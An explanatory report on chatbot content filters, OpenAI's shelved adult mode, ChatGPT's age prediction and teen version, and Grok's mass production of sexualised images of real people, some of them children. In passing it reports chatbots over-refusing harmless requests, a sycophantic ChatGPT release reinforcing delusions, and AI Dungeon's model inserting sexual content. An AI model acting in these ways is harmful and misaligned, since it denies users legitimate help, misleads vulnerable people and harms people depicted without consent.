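# Sexual content, relationship advice and mental-health conversations in general-purpose chatbots: the risks of loosening content filters

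## How chatbot filters work and why these topics were filtered

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers users in ordinary language and is marketed for any task. The best known are ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic), Copilot (Microsoft), Meta AI and Grok (xAI). Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI use the same technology, but their makers market them as a friend, partner or character.

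People talk to both kinds of product about sex, their partners and how bad they feel. The makers of general-purpose chatbots at first restricted much of this talk. They have since allowed some topics, restricted some again and faced lawsuits over others. One drawback of restriction is that a chatbot that declines to write pornography may also decline to answer a question about contraception. Engineers call refusing a harmless or useful request over-refusal.

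A content filter, in the broad sense, is any measure that keeps a chatbot from producing or continuing certain content. Companies combine several such measures, so a decision to "loosen the filter" may change only one of them.

### Where a filter can sit

The earliest place to filter is the training data. OpenAI removes child sexual abuse material before training so that the model does not learn to produce it. The company also reports confirmed material to the authorities.

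The next step is refusal training. Once a model has learned to continue text, the company trains it on sample requests and rewards replies that follow the company's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave as the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which apply unless somebody asks for something else. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not fully follow the spec. Training lags behind changes to the rules and cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere.

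System instructions are text that the company, or a developer who builds on its model, places before the conversation. They can be changed quickly because the model doesn't need new training. For example, a developer can add a few lines to stop a homework helper from discussing romance, and can rewrite them in an afternoon. These instructions can change the model's default behavior but can't override its hard rules.

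A classifier is a separate model that scores a message for a category such as sexual content or self-harm, and can block or flag it. A company can run one on the user's message before the chatbot answers, and another on the answer before the user sees it. In an October 2025 document on user safety, OpenAI described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside outside tools and blocklists for child abuse material. Smaller developers can now build their own classifiers. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced written teen-safety policies that a developer can give to a freely downloadable safety model, which then works as a classifier.

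Two further measures are routing and account-level rules. Routing passes a conversation to a different, more careful model. Account-level rules apply to everything a user does and are usually based on age. People who break or circumvent the rules may lose access under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

The layers apply in sequence when, for example, an adult writing a novel asks ChatGPT for a love scene between two characters who met at school. The system first checks the account, because users who gave an age under 18 at sign-up get stricter treatment. A classifier then scores the request. The word "school" raises the score for sexual content involving minors, even though the characters may be forty by the time of the scene. If the score is above a certain level, the system blocks the request. Otherwise, the model has to work out the characters' ages from context.

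Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), sexual content involving minors is the only category that the model must never produce. The model should refuse such a request and offer to write a related story without sexual detail. Erotica about adults is "sensitive" content, which the model may produce only in particular contexts, such as educational, medical or historical ones. OpenAI also wants the model to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, so a novelist will probably get the romance without the explicit part. A classifier that checks the output can still withhold the finished scene, even though the request passed.

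A user who writes that they are exhausted and want it to be over could be talking about a job, a marriage or their life. Blocking the message would leave someone who may be in danger with only an error notice, so the classifier's score is more useful for deciding which model replies. OpenAI routes conversations that show signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, even if the user had picked a faster model. The model's training should then produce a supportive reply that includes details of a crisis line and no information about suicide methods. OpenAI takes extra care with teenagers when conversations involve self-harm and suicide, romantic or sexualised role-play, or requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

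The same filters process requests for erotica and messages about self-harm, but the two call for different responses. A company that refuses to write erotica risks little more than annoying a customer, while refusing to discuss self-harm can harm the person who raised it.

### What a threshold trades away

The company chooses a threshold, the score at which a classifier triggers action. Moving it reduces one kind of error but increases another.

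OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in every million. Suppose a self-harm classifier screens a million messages at that rate, with error rates invented here for illustration. With a high threshold, it catches 60 per cent of the 500 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other messages, so it misses 200 cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms. With a low threshold, it catches 95 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, so it misses 25 cases and raises about 20,000 false alarms. Lowering the threshold adds more than a hundred false alarms for each additional case found, and leaves only one flag in 43 correct.

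Which setting is better? It depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Say it is *c* times worse, and say the score *p* is an honest probability that the case is real. Then intervening is worthwhile whenever *p* × *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is the same as

*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*).

The company should act at a probability of 1 per cent if a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, and at 10 per cent if it is nine times worse.

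The value of *c* depends on what the company does once the classifier flags a message. Showing a helpline number does almost no harm to a user who did not need it, so the threshold can be very low. A refusal does more harm, and a banned account or a call to the police does far more. It therefore makes sense to have several thresholds for one classifier, with the gentlest response at the lowest score. People who argue about whether a filter is "too strict" often confuse the threshold with the severity of the response, but a company can change either without the other.

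Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a more accurate classifier or more context, such as the user's age or the earlier part of the conversation.

Some harms fit this scheme badly. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A warm reply to somebody who plans to leave a spouse may be good support or sycophancy, depending on facts missing from the chat, and a list of forbidden words can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's Model Spec treats avoiding sycophancy as a default of good conduct rather than a hard rule. A company can still measure sycophancy across many test conversations. In a New York Times opinion article, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, says such a check costs less than ten dollars in computing power. He writes that a version of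 ChatGPT released in spring 2025 reinforced users' delusions before OpenAI withdrew it, and that the company later admitted it had not run such a check before the release.

### AI Dungeon, 2021

OpenAI's early rule against erotica originated with AI Dungeon, a game that the Utah start-up Latitude launched in December 2019. The player typed an action, and OpenAI's language model wrote what happened next. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game gained 100,000 players in its first month and moved to GPT-3, OpenAI's stronger commercial model, in July 2020. OpenAI required most of its customers to run filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude.

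Some players valued the game for its erotic writing. Others complained that it introduced sex unprompted, for instance when they only wanted to ride a dragon somewhere. From the first months, players also reported that it sometimes included children in sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that blocked certain words, and some users found the erotic prose improved because the model used euphemisms instead.

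According to WIRED, OpenAI discovered through a new monitoring system in April 2021 that some players were steering the game into sexual stories about children. OpenAI demanded immediate action, and Latitude turned on a new filter. Players protested, some because they got warnings for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" and others because staff would now read private fiction about consenting adults.

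Latitude has since published its own, unusually frank account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. OpenAI had let Latitude choose between creating its own filters at very short notice and using OpenAI's, which Latitude thought too restrictive for an adventure game. Latitude rushed out a simple filter that automatically banned players, some of them in error. Community members then discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too. Some players had lost their accounts over passages the model had written. Latitude stopped reading stories manually in August 2021 and later changed its main AI supplier.

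Latitude based its harshest penalty on its least accurate classifier. It also applied the filter at the wrong stage, since part of the problem lay in the training data.

Latitude says it became aware of the stories and then approached OpenAI, whereas OpenAI told WIRED that its own monitoring had found them. Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, recalls in DT Next that sometimes users turned the stories sexual and sometimes the AI did. Adler also cites an analysis in which more than 30 per cent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. That is close to a figure from 2021, when a player exploited a security flaw to download stories from four days in April, searched 188,000 of them for sexually explicit words, and found such words in 31 per cent. Word-matching gives a rough idea of how much sexual content the game contained, but it cannot show how often the model introduced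 it.

After months of debate, Adler writes, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether.

### Why companies filtered these topics

Sexual material involving children is the clearest case for filtering. It is illegal in many forms, and hardly anybody defends it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told WIRED in 2021 that some moderation decisions are hard, "but not this one". OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, of November 2026, announced a new detection tool and interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. The difficulty is practical, because a text model cannot reliably tell how old a fictional character is. A filter strict enough to catch every case will also block harmless text, such as a mention of an eight-year-old laptop.

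The user's age is a separate problem, because text that is lawful and harmless for an adult may be unlawful and harmful for a twelve-year-old. A company that does not know which of its users are children must either treat everyone as a child or accept that some children will see adult material. Sexual content about real people who have not consented to it harms people who may never have used the chatbot, so checking users' ages cannot prevent that harm.

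Companies also have commercial reasons to filter these topics. Apple's App Store rules exclude overtly sexual or pornographic apps, and card networks place extra demands on merchants who sell adult content. Companies also have reputations to protect. OpenAI's Model Spec opens with three aims, one of which is to maintain the company's "license to operate". It is unclear how far app stores and card companies influenced the original ban, and Adler does not cite them as a reason for it.

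Adler writes in DT Next that the team was worried about the intensity of users' emotional attachment to chatbots, and about the danger of volatile sexual exchanges for people with mental-health problems, rather than about erotica itself. According to Adler, OpenAI lacked the tools to manage this safely, so it waited. If this is right, proof of age would address only part of the original concern, since adults also become attached to chatbots and have mental-health problems. The explanation should be treated with some caution, because Adler gave it in 2025, after a year of independent study of chatbots and mental health and while arguing against OpenAI's plan to readmit erotica. The 2021 reporting covers children, false alarms and privacy, but doesn't mention attachment.

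Developers had two reasons to filter conversations about mental distress. The first was the risk of giving a wrong answer in a crisis. For a suicidal person the harm may be irreversible, and a chatbot cannot see the person, phone a relative or check on them the next morning. The second was professional licensing. US states generally reserve psychotherapy for licensed practitioners, who train for years, answer to a board and can lose the right to practise. A chatbot that offers a diagnosis or a course of treatment comes close to practising psychotherapy without those controls. These are reasons for a chatbot not to act as a therapist, but they are weak arguments against listening or giving somebody a helpline number, and they do not justify a filter that blocks all mention of suicide.

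### How common such conversations are

*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and other economists at OpenAI and elsewhere, used automated classifiers to sort about a million conversations by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role-play for 0.4 per cent. Anthropic's study of the same year, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship*, began with about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9 per cent were "affective", meaning that people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 per cent.

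ChatGPT's users sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so even 1.9 per cent comes to nearly 50 million a day. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Adler objected in DT Next that OpenAI had released these figures without earlier ones for comparison, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the situation was improving.

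The low figures for sex and romance may also be a poor guide to demand, because both companies counted conversations on products that discouraged such talk. Anthropic's usage policy forbids erotic chat, and the OpenAI sample left out users who gave their age as under 18. In AI Dungeon, where the filters were weak and the purpose was fiction, the share was near a third. A general-purpose chatbot without filters would presumably fall somewhere between, but that range is too wide to predict much about what would happen if a company allowed these conversations.

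### What the main providers allow

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the rules under five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the "red line" principles unchanged. None of the headings in his comparison mentions erotica or self-harm, which is weak evidence that the earlier rules on both survived. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an earlier update, in August, on which "relational interactions" are appropriate for teenagers. In the meantime, OpenAI also made and then dropped a plan for an adult mode, which would have let adults have erotic text chats with ChatGPT.

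The other companies publish less, and in scattered places. Anthropic has a usage policy, Google has guidelines for its Gemini app, Microsoft has a code of conduct for its AI services, and xAI has an acceptable use policy. The companies' public statements are the best guide to Microsoft's position on romance and to most of Meta's. The table's OpenAI row draws on texts from October 2025 to August 2026. The other rows draw on rules and statements from 2025, which the companies may have revised since, so they are only a starting point for the end of 2026.

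| Provider | Erotica | Romantic role-play | Self-harm talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only in particular contexts, such as educational or medical ones | Extra care with under-18s | Support and crisis resources; a reasoning model for acute distress |
| Anthropic | Ban, including erotic chat | Discouraged through training | Support allowed; ban on promoting or facilitating self-harm |
| Google | Ban on pornographic and erotic output | No separate category in the Gemini guidelines | Ban on instructions |
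| Meta | Internal standards, not public in full | Open to adults; restrictions for teenagers | Teenagers directed to expert resources |
| Microsoft | Ruled out, for adults too | Ruled out, along with flirtation | Ban on encouragement and instructions |
| xAI | Available to adults in some modes; ban on sexualising children and on pornographic likenesses of real people | Sold as a feature, through companion characters | Ban on promoting serious harm to oneself |

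## OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT

After the AI Dungeon affair of 2021, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. In May 2024, it first raised the possibility of lifting the ban, in the first draft of its Model Spec. The draft still barred its models from producing "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, meaning anything out of place in a professional conversation, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs or unsolicited profanity. But in a note to the rule, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*, OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content "in age-appropriate contexts".

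Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, explained the note in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2024). OpenAI hoped to start a conversation about whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images. Jang wanted users to have as much control as the law and other people's rights allow. She ruled out deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people, and denied that the company was trying to create AI porn.

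The following February, OpenAI (2025) loosened the rule. It moved erotica into the "sensitive" category and allowed the model to produce it in creative contexts as well. OpenAI also reported that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode". It was looking for a way to offer erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings, in ChatGPT and to developers who build on its models, while still prohibiting sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

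This changed less for people who wanted an explicit story than the word "creative" suggests. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The model may refuse, or it may write the scene without explicit detail. An explicit version counts as a violation, even though the request is plainly for fiction.

Altman went further in October 2025, promising in a post on X that verified adults would have access to erotica from December, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, he said that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental-health risks, and that new tools had since mitigated them. Users whose age OpenAI could not confirm would get the settings for teenagers. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that the promise built on its latest Model Spec. A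 researcher Fortune interviewed thought that such a public announcement might also be a signal to users who had been demanding the feature.

### The case for allowing it

The main argument for allowing erotica is adult autonomy. Adults can buy erotic novels without asking permission, and a private text about invented characters exposes no real person. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced the February rules, committed OpenAI to letting people explore, debate and create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". Fortune's report describes the change as a move away from "AI paternalism".

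A restriction that prevents real harm to the user isn't "arbitrary", although it may still be paternalistic. People who defend an adult's right to take risks usually add that the adult should know what the risks are. In 2025 OpenAI could not tell its users how months of explicit conversation with a chatbot would affect them, and it later decided that it needed long-term research on the question. The comparison with a novel is also limited, because a chatbot can reply to the user, remember their name and suggest continuing late at night.

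Fiction writers complain more specifically that ChatGPT refuses to write explicit scenes even though OpenAI's rules permit "creative" erotica. A post on OpenAI's own forum in late 2025, *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, accused the company of "sterilizing art" and asked for an adult mode with age verification. The user had asked ChatGPT about the coming change, and it replied that it would never allow explicit content again. A chatbot is a poor source on its maker's plans, but the gap between policy and behaviour is plausible, since OpenAI admits that training lags behind changes to its rules.

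Another argument for allowing erotica is that people already use ChatGPT for it. The online essay *OpenAI's NSFW policy* describes users who sext with ChatGPT and ignore the app's warnings. Its author, who calls these thoughts exploratory, welcomes OpenAI's interest in erotica and asks what limits the company should set. If the behaviour is common, a ban mainly prevents OpenAI from designing for it well. It may not be common. The usage studies from OpenAI and Anthropic found few sexual conversations, although the products studied discouraged them.

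Sexual health and education make a weaker case for adult mode than they first appear to. A chatbot can explain how contraception works without writing erotica, and OpenAI's rules have allowed factual answers about sex since the first draft of the Model Spec. The February 2025 version includes an example in which a user bluntly asks what happens during intercourse. It lists a factual explanation as the correct reply and a refusal on the ground that the model can't produce erotic content as a violation. OpenAI evidently thought such refusals were likely enough to train against. It could prevent them by training a model to tell medical questions from requests for pornography, without allowing any erotica.

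Little evidence exists on how often chatbots refuse questions about sexual health. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published some indirect evidence in its October 2026 risk assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens*. Its testers used accounts registered to teenagers, which ChatGPT treats most cautiously, and found the advice on puberty and coming out generally appropriate. When a tester posing as a 13-year-old asked about the timing of her first period, ChatGPT answered correctly and referred her to a paediatrician. If ChatGPT answers such questions for a child, it probably answers them for adults. But the testers weren't measuring refusals, and puberty is an easier subject than pain during sex or an infection caught from an affair.

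### Delays, objections and the end of the plan

OpenAI did not allow erotica in ChatGPT in December 2025 as planned. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave early 2026 as the new date, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. At the start of March, OpenAI postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users.

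By then it was fairly clear that adult mode would produce erotic text but no explicit images, audio or video. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites Wall Street Journal reporting that a spokesperson called the output smut rather than pornography. Leaving out images removed the most obvious route to sexual deepfakes, but did nothing to prevent users from becoming attached to the chatbot through conversation.

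OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight outside researchers and experts, worried most about users becoming attached to ChatGPT. According to Engadget, the council unanimously warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access it. One member, thinking of people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI continued the work despite the warnings.

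Altman's promise rested on the claim that new tools had brought the mental-health risks under control. Steven Adler had already criticized that claim because outsiders had no earlier figures to check it against.

OpenAI's engineers also struggled to get explicit material reliably out of models that had been trained to avoid it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. When they added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Latitude had a similar problem with AI Dungeon, where some of the unsafe material came from the training data. Refusal training and data filtering shape the model itself, so a company can't turn them off for one group of users as it might turn off a block on certain words.

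Some employees asked what erotic chat had to do with OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Smaller firms that attract less scrutiny already served the market, as did xAI's less restricted chatbot, Grok. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them in a document for investors as one of the main risks to its business. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. This is a reasonable guess, since the work had continued after the council objected.

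On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The company wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Researchers have run controlled trials of emotional dependence on chatbots, but none that lasted years. People inside OpenAI had also discussed dropping the project altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

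As of December 2026, adult mode remains shelved. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that the project still had no launch date and that requests for erotica were still subject to ChatGPT's usual restrictions. Because OpenAI never released the feature, the people who have lost out so far are adults who wanted it and writers who planned around a promised date.

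### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI did release the age-prediction system that adult mode would have relied on. In *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026), the company presented the system as both a protection for teenagers and a way to "treat adults like adults".

The system is a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. Its inputs include the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when the user is active and how that changes over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. None of these signals proves a user's age, since a teacher may ask about algebra homework every afternoon and a teenager with insomnia may be active at the same hours as a night-shift worker. The model may revise its estimate as more activity accumulates.

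If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teenage version, which restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic violence and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI says it also defaults to this safer version when it is unsure of the user's age or has incomplete information. An adult in the teenage version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using the account with the restrictions.

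To lift the restrictions, the adult verifies their age through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It checks the date of birth on the document and compares the photograph with the selfie. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an estimate of the user's age but never the images, which Persona deletes within seven days. After the check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age.

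### What a 12 per cent error rate means

At one point in development, the Wall Street Journal reported, the system took about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week. So

0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

minors a week would have had the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but a small percentage of a very large number of children is still a large number of children.

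The Next Web reports that the system could misclassify roughly 10 per cent of all users, which would include adults mistaken for teenagers. Applied to minors alone, that rate would mean 10 million misclassified. Neither this figure nor the 12 million measures how many children would have read erotica, since many would never have asked for it. The total also depends on how OpenAI would have checked ages, which the press reports leave unclear. Altman promised erotica to verified adults, and The Decoder found planned age verification in the app's code, but The Next Web describes a system based on prediction instead of firm identity checks. If every user had needed to show a document, far fewer than 12 million minors could have gained access.

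OpenAI could reduce the 12 million by making the system more suspicious. The price is that it then suspects more adults. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion as of September 2026, which leaves about 900 million adults. Suppose that the setting that misses 12 per cent of minors also mistakes 5 per cent of adults for teenagers, and that a stricter setting misses only 3 per cent of minors but mistakes 20 per cent of adults. (Only the 12 per cent comes from reporting. The other rates are invented to show the trade.)

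| Setting | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 12 million | 45 million |
| Stricter | 3 million | 180 million |

The stricter setting keeps out 9 million more minors and sends 135 million more adults to the teenage version, or 15 adults for each minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a child than to inconvenience an adult, and the threshold rule for the self-harm classifier applies here too. About a tenth of ChatGPT's users are minors, so an account OpenAI knows nothing about has roughly a 10 per cent chance of belonging to one. If OpenAI thinks missing a child is more than nine times as bad as misjudging an adult, it should treat every such account as a teenager's until it learns more.

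Adult mode would have made mistakes about a user's age more serious for both children and adults. ChatGPT doesn't currently offer erotica to anyone, so a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult gains relatively little sexual material. With adult mode on, the same mistake would give the child explicit text. Adults mistaken for minors now lose some role-play, and most will never notice. With adult mode, those who wanted erotica would have had to show their face or passport to get it.

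The check reduces users' privacy even if it works as OpenAI describes. Users have to trust Persona to hold an image for up to a week and then delete it on time. Someone without a suitable document or a camera may be unable to pass. The prediction model also intrudes on privacy, because it analyses the habits and topics of users who have never asked for anything sensitive. A user who objects can avoid this by verifying with Persona, if their account offers the option, but must then share personal information with Persona instead. Several US states have passed or proposed laws that require age checks for adult material, so a company that opened this content might not be free to rely on prediction alone.

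The 12 per cent figure is now old, and OpenAI has not published a newer one. It gave no error rate in its January announcement or on the help page, which it was still updating in November 2026.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, five months after it shelved adult mode, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. It runs on the same models as ordinary ChatGPT, with settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that switch on when the user gives an age in that range or the system estimates one. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) goes beyond OpenAI's existing block on sexual and romantic role-play. With these users, the company also wants the model to avoid romantic wording, do nothing to foster emotional reliance and never suggest that it has feelings.

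Parents can add their own controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, by linking their account to the teenager's. They can then set Quiet Hours, when the app is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats begin in a tutoring mode. They also get an alert in certain high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm, violence or, since September 2026, eating disorders. Parents cannot read the conversations, and teenagers can remove the link at any time. Before testing the product, Common Sense Media argued in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a separate experience for minors was the right direction. It also argued that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand them or don't use them.

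The organisation could compare ChatGPT before and after the launch because it happened to have been testing it on teenage accounts since July. After the launch, it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts until late September. The two rounds totalled more than 4,000 prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource.

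ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play, before and after the launch. It did less well when the romance was implied, answering in the role of a partner when a tester asked whether it was cheating on them or had seen any attractive men at the gym. The filter may have learned to recognize sexual requests but not relationships. The testers found the same weakness in 168 prompts about friendship and attachment. ChatGPT turned down a declared crush but offered to keep chatting as friends, and most replies were nearly the same as before the launch.

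Some of the mental-health results rose and others fell. The table shows the share of replies to the 201 serious prompts that contained each kind of help.

| Kind of help | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

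For suicide and self-harm prompts, the share of replies with a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent. That is about 20 replies, a drop chance alone would not easily produce. The share of cases ChatGPT caught fell from 77 to 74 per cent, but that is only six replies and may mean nothing. More importantly, both figures are well below Common Sense Media's standard of 95 per cent. Clinical reviewers nevertheless judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. The replies had become about half as long, but harder to read.

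Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teenage settings might not have caused these differences. The testers also did not measure how closely their scorers agreed. The figures are better evidence of how ChatGPT behaved with teenagers in September than of the launch's effect.

The test of parental alerts is the most disputed. The testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts and held conversations of up to an hour in which they explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent received an alert. In the longer tests, on accounts with weeks of such conversations, four alerts arrived. Two came before the launch, one of them three days late, and two came after it, both within the hour. Common Sense Media concluded that the alerts depend more on accumulated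 history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

OpenAI, which saw a draft before publication, replied that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and then added this requirement to a help article. Common Sense Media checked its accounts, found that some had been linked for longer than that, and stood by its interpretation. It is hard to judge how much of the result still holds without knowing how many accounts had been linked long enough. But a parent who linked an account in September because they were worried about that same evening would not have known about the delay either.

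The tutoring features were easy to bypass. ChatGPT often offered students a button marked "Show me the answer", and with Study Mode off it completed all 80 assignments the testers submitted. Tangermann (2026) recounted in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* that a Business Insider reporter had already got ChatGPT to write an essay at launch, and that OpenAI had replied that it was still developing a feature that was "just rolling out today". Common Sense Media rated the whole product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Robbie Torney, who directs its AI programmes, said in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that parents who took the announcement at face value would not realise how little had changed.

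The most telling test for adult mode was of age prediction. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then posed as young adolescents. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, locker combinations, puberty and needing a lift from their parents. Some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account was moved to the teenage version or asked for verification.

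This can't be converted into an error rate. The accounts were new, adults ran them all from the San Francisco area, and a system that relies on patterns over time may need more than a week. Still, if it caught 88 per cent of minors and each account were an independent trial, the chance of even three accounts all going undetected would be 0.12³, or about one in 580. Either the system performs much worse on new accounts with a false birth date, which a teenager looking for erotica would probably start with, or it gives too little weight to what the user writes.

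Common Sense Media proposes treating every user as a minor until they verify that they are an adult. That would close the gap except for children who pass the check with someone else's face or ID. It would also require up to 900 million adults to prove their age to use the full version of ChatGPT, including those who have never used it for anything intimate.

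## Grok and sexual images of real people

Even an accurate age check covers only the person using the chatbot. In January 2026 Grok produced a huge number of sexual images, and most of the people they harmed had not asked it for anything. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, offers Grok in an app, on a website and on X, Musk's social network. Any X user can mention Grok's account under a post, and Grok's reply, including any image, appears there publicly.

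### What xAI allowed

When xAI announced Grok in 2023, it marketed the chatbot as less restricted than its rivals, promising answers to "spicy" questions that most other systems rejected. Musk presented the project as a way to combat bias in AI. In July 2025, the company added animated companion characters to the app. The best known, Ani, was an anime-style young woman who flirted with users and could appear in lingerie. In August, xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce NSFW content, according to TechSpot.

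Flirting with Ani exposes nobody else because she is invented, but editing photographs can expose real people. Users had been getting Grok to undress women in pictures since at least May 2025, and in December xAI released new image-editing features. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users edited ordinary photos that people had posted online. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

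Musk explained the rules most clearly in mid-January, when he wrote that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow topless nudity of imaginary adults, as in an R-rated film, but not of real ones. He also accused the British government, which was considering a ban on X, of wanting "any excuse for censorship". These arguments for adult fiction and free expression are close to OpenAI's case for adult mode. They don't justify digitally undressing a stranger, and X did not defend the practice and professed "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity.

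Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues more harshly that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. A team that small could be a sign of neglect as easily as of intent, but either way it was too small to check a feature that could alter anybody's photograph.

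### How many images Grok made

Three groups examined samples of the images that Grok posted on X. They used different definitions, which explains much of the difference between their results.

| Source | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
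| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to about 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing or with sexual fluids | 65% |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Applying its figure of 41 per cent to the 4.4 million images gives the estimate of 1.8 million, which the reporters called conservative.

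The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images and labelled them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 sexualised images and 101 sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation. Scaled up to a total of 4.6 million images, the counts give estimates of about 3 million and 23,000 respectively.

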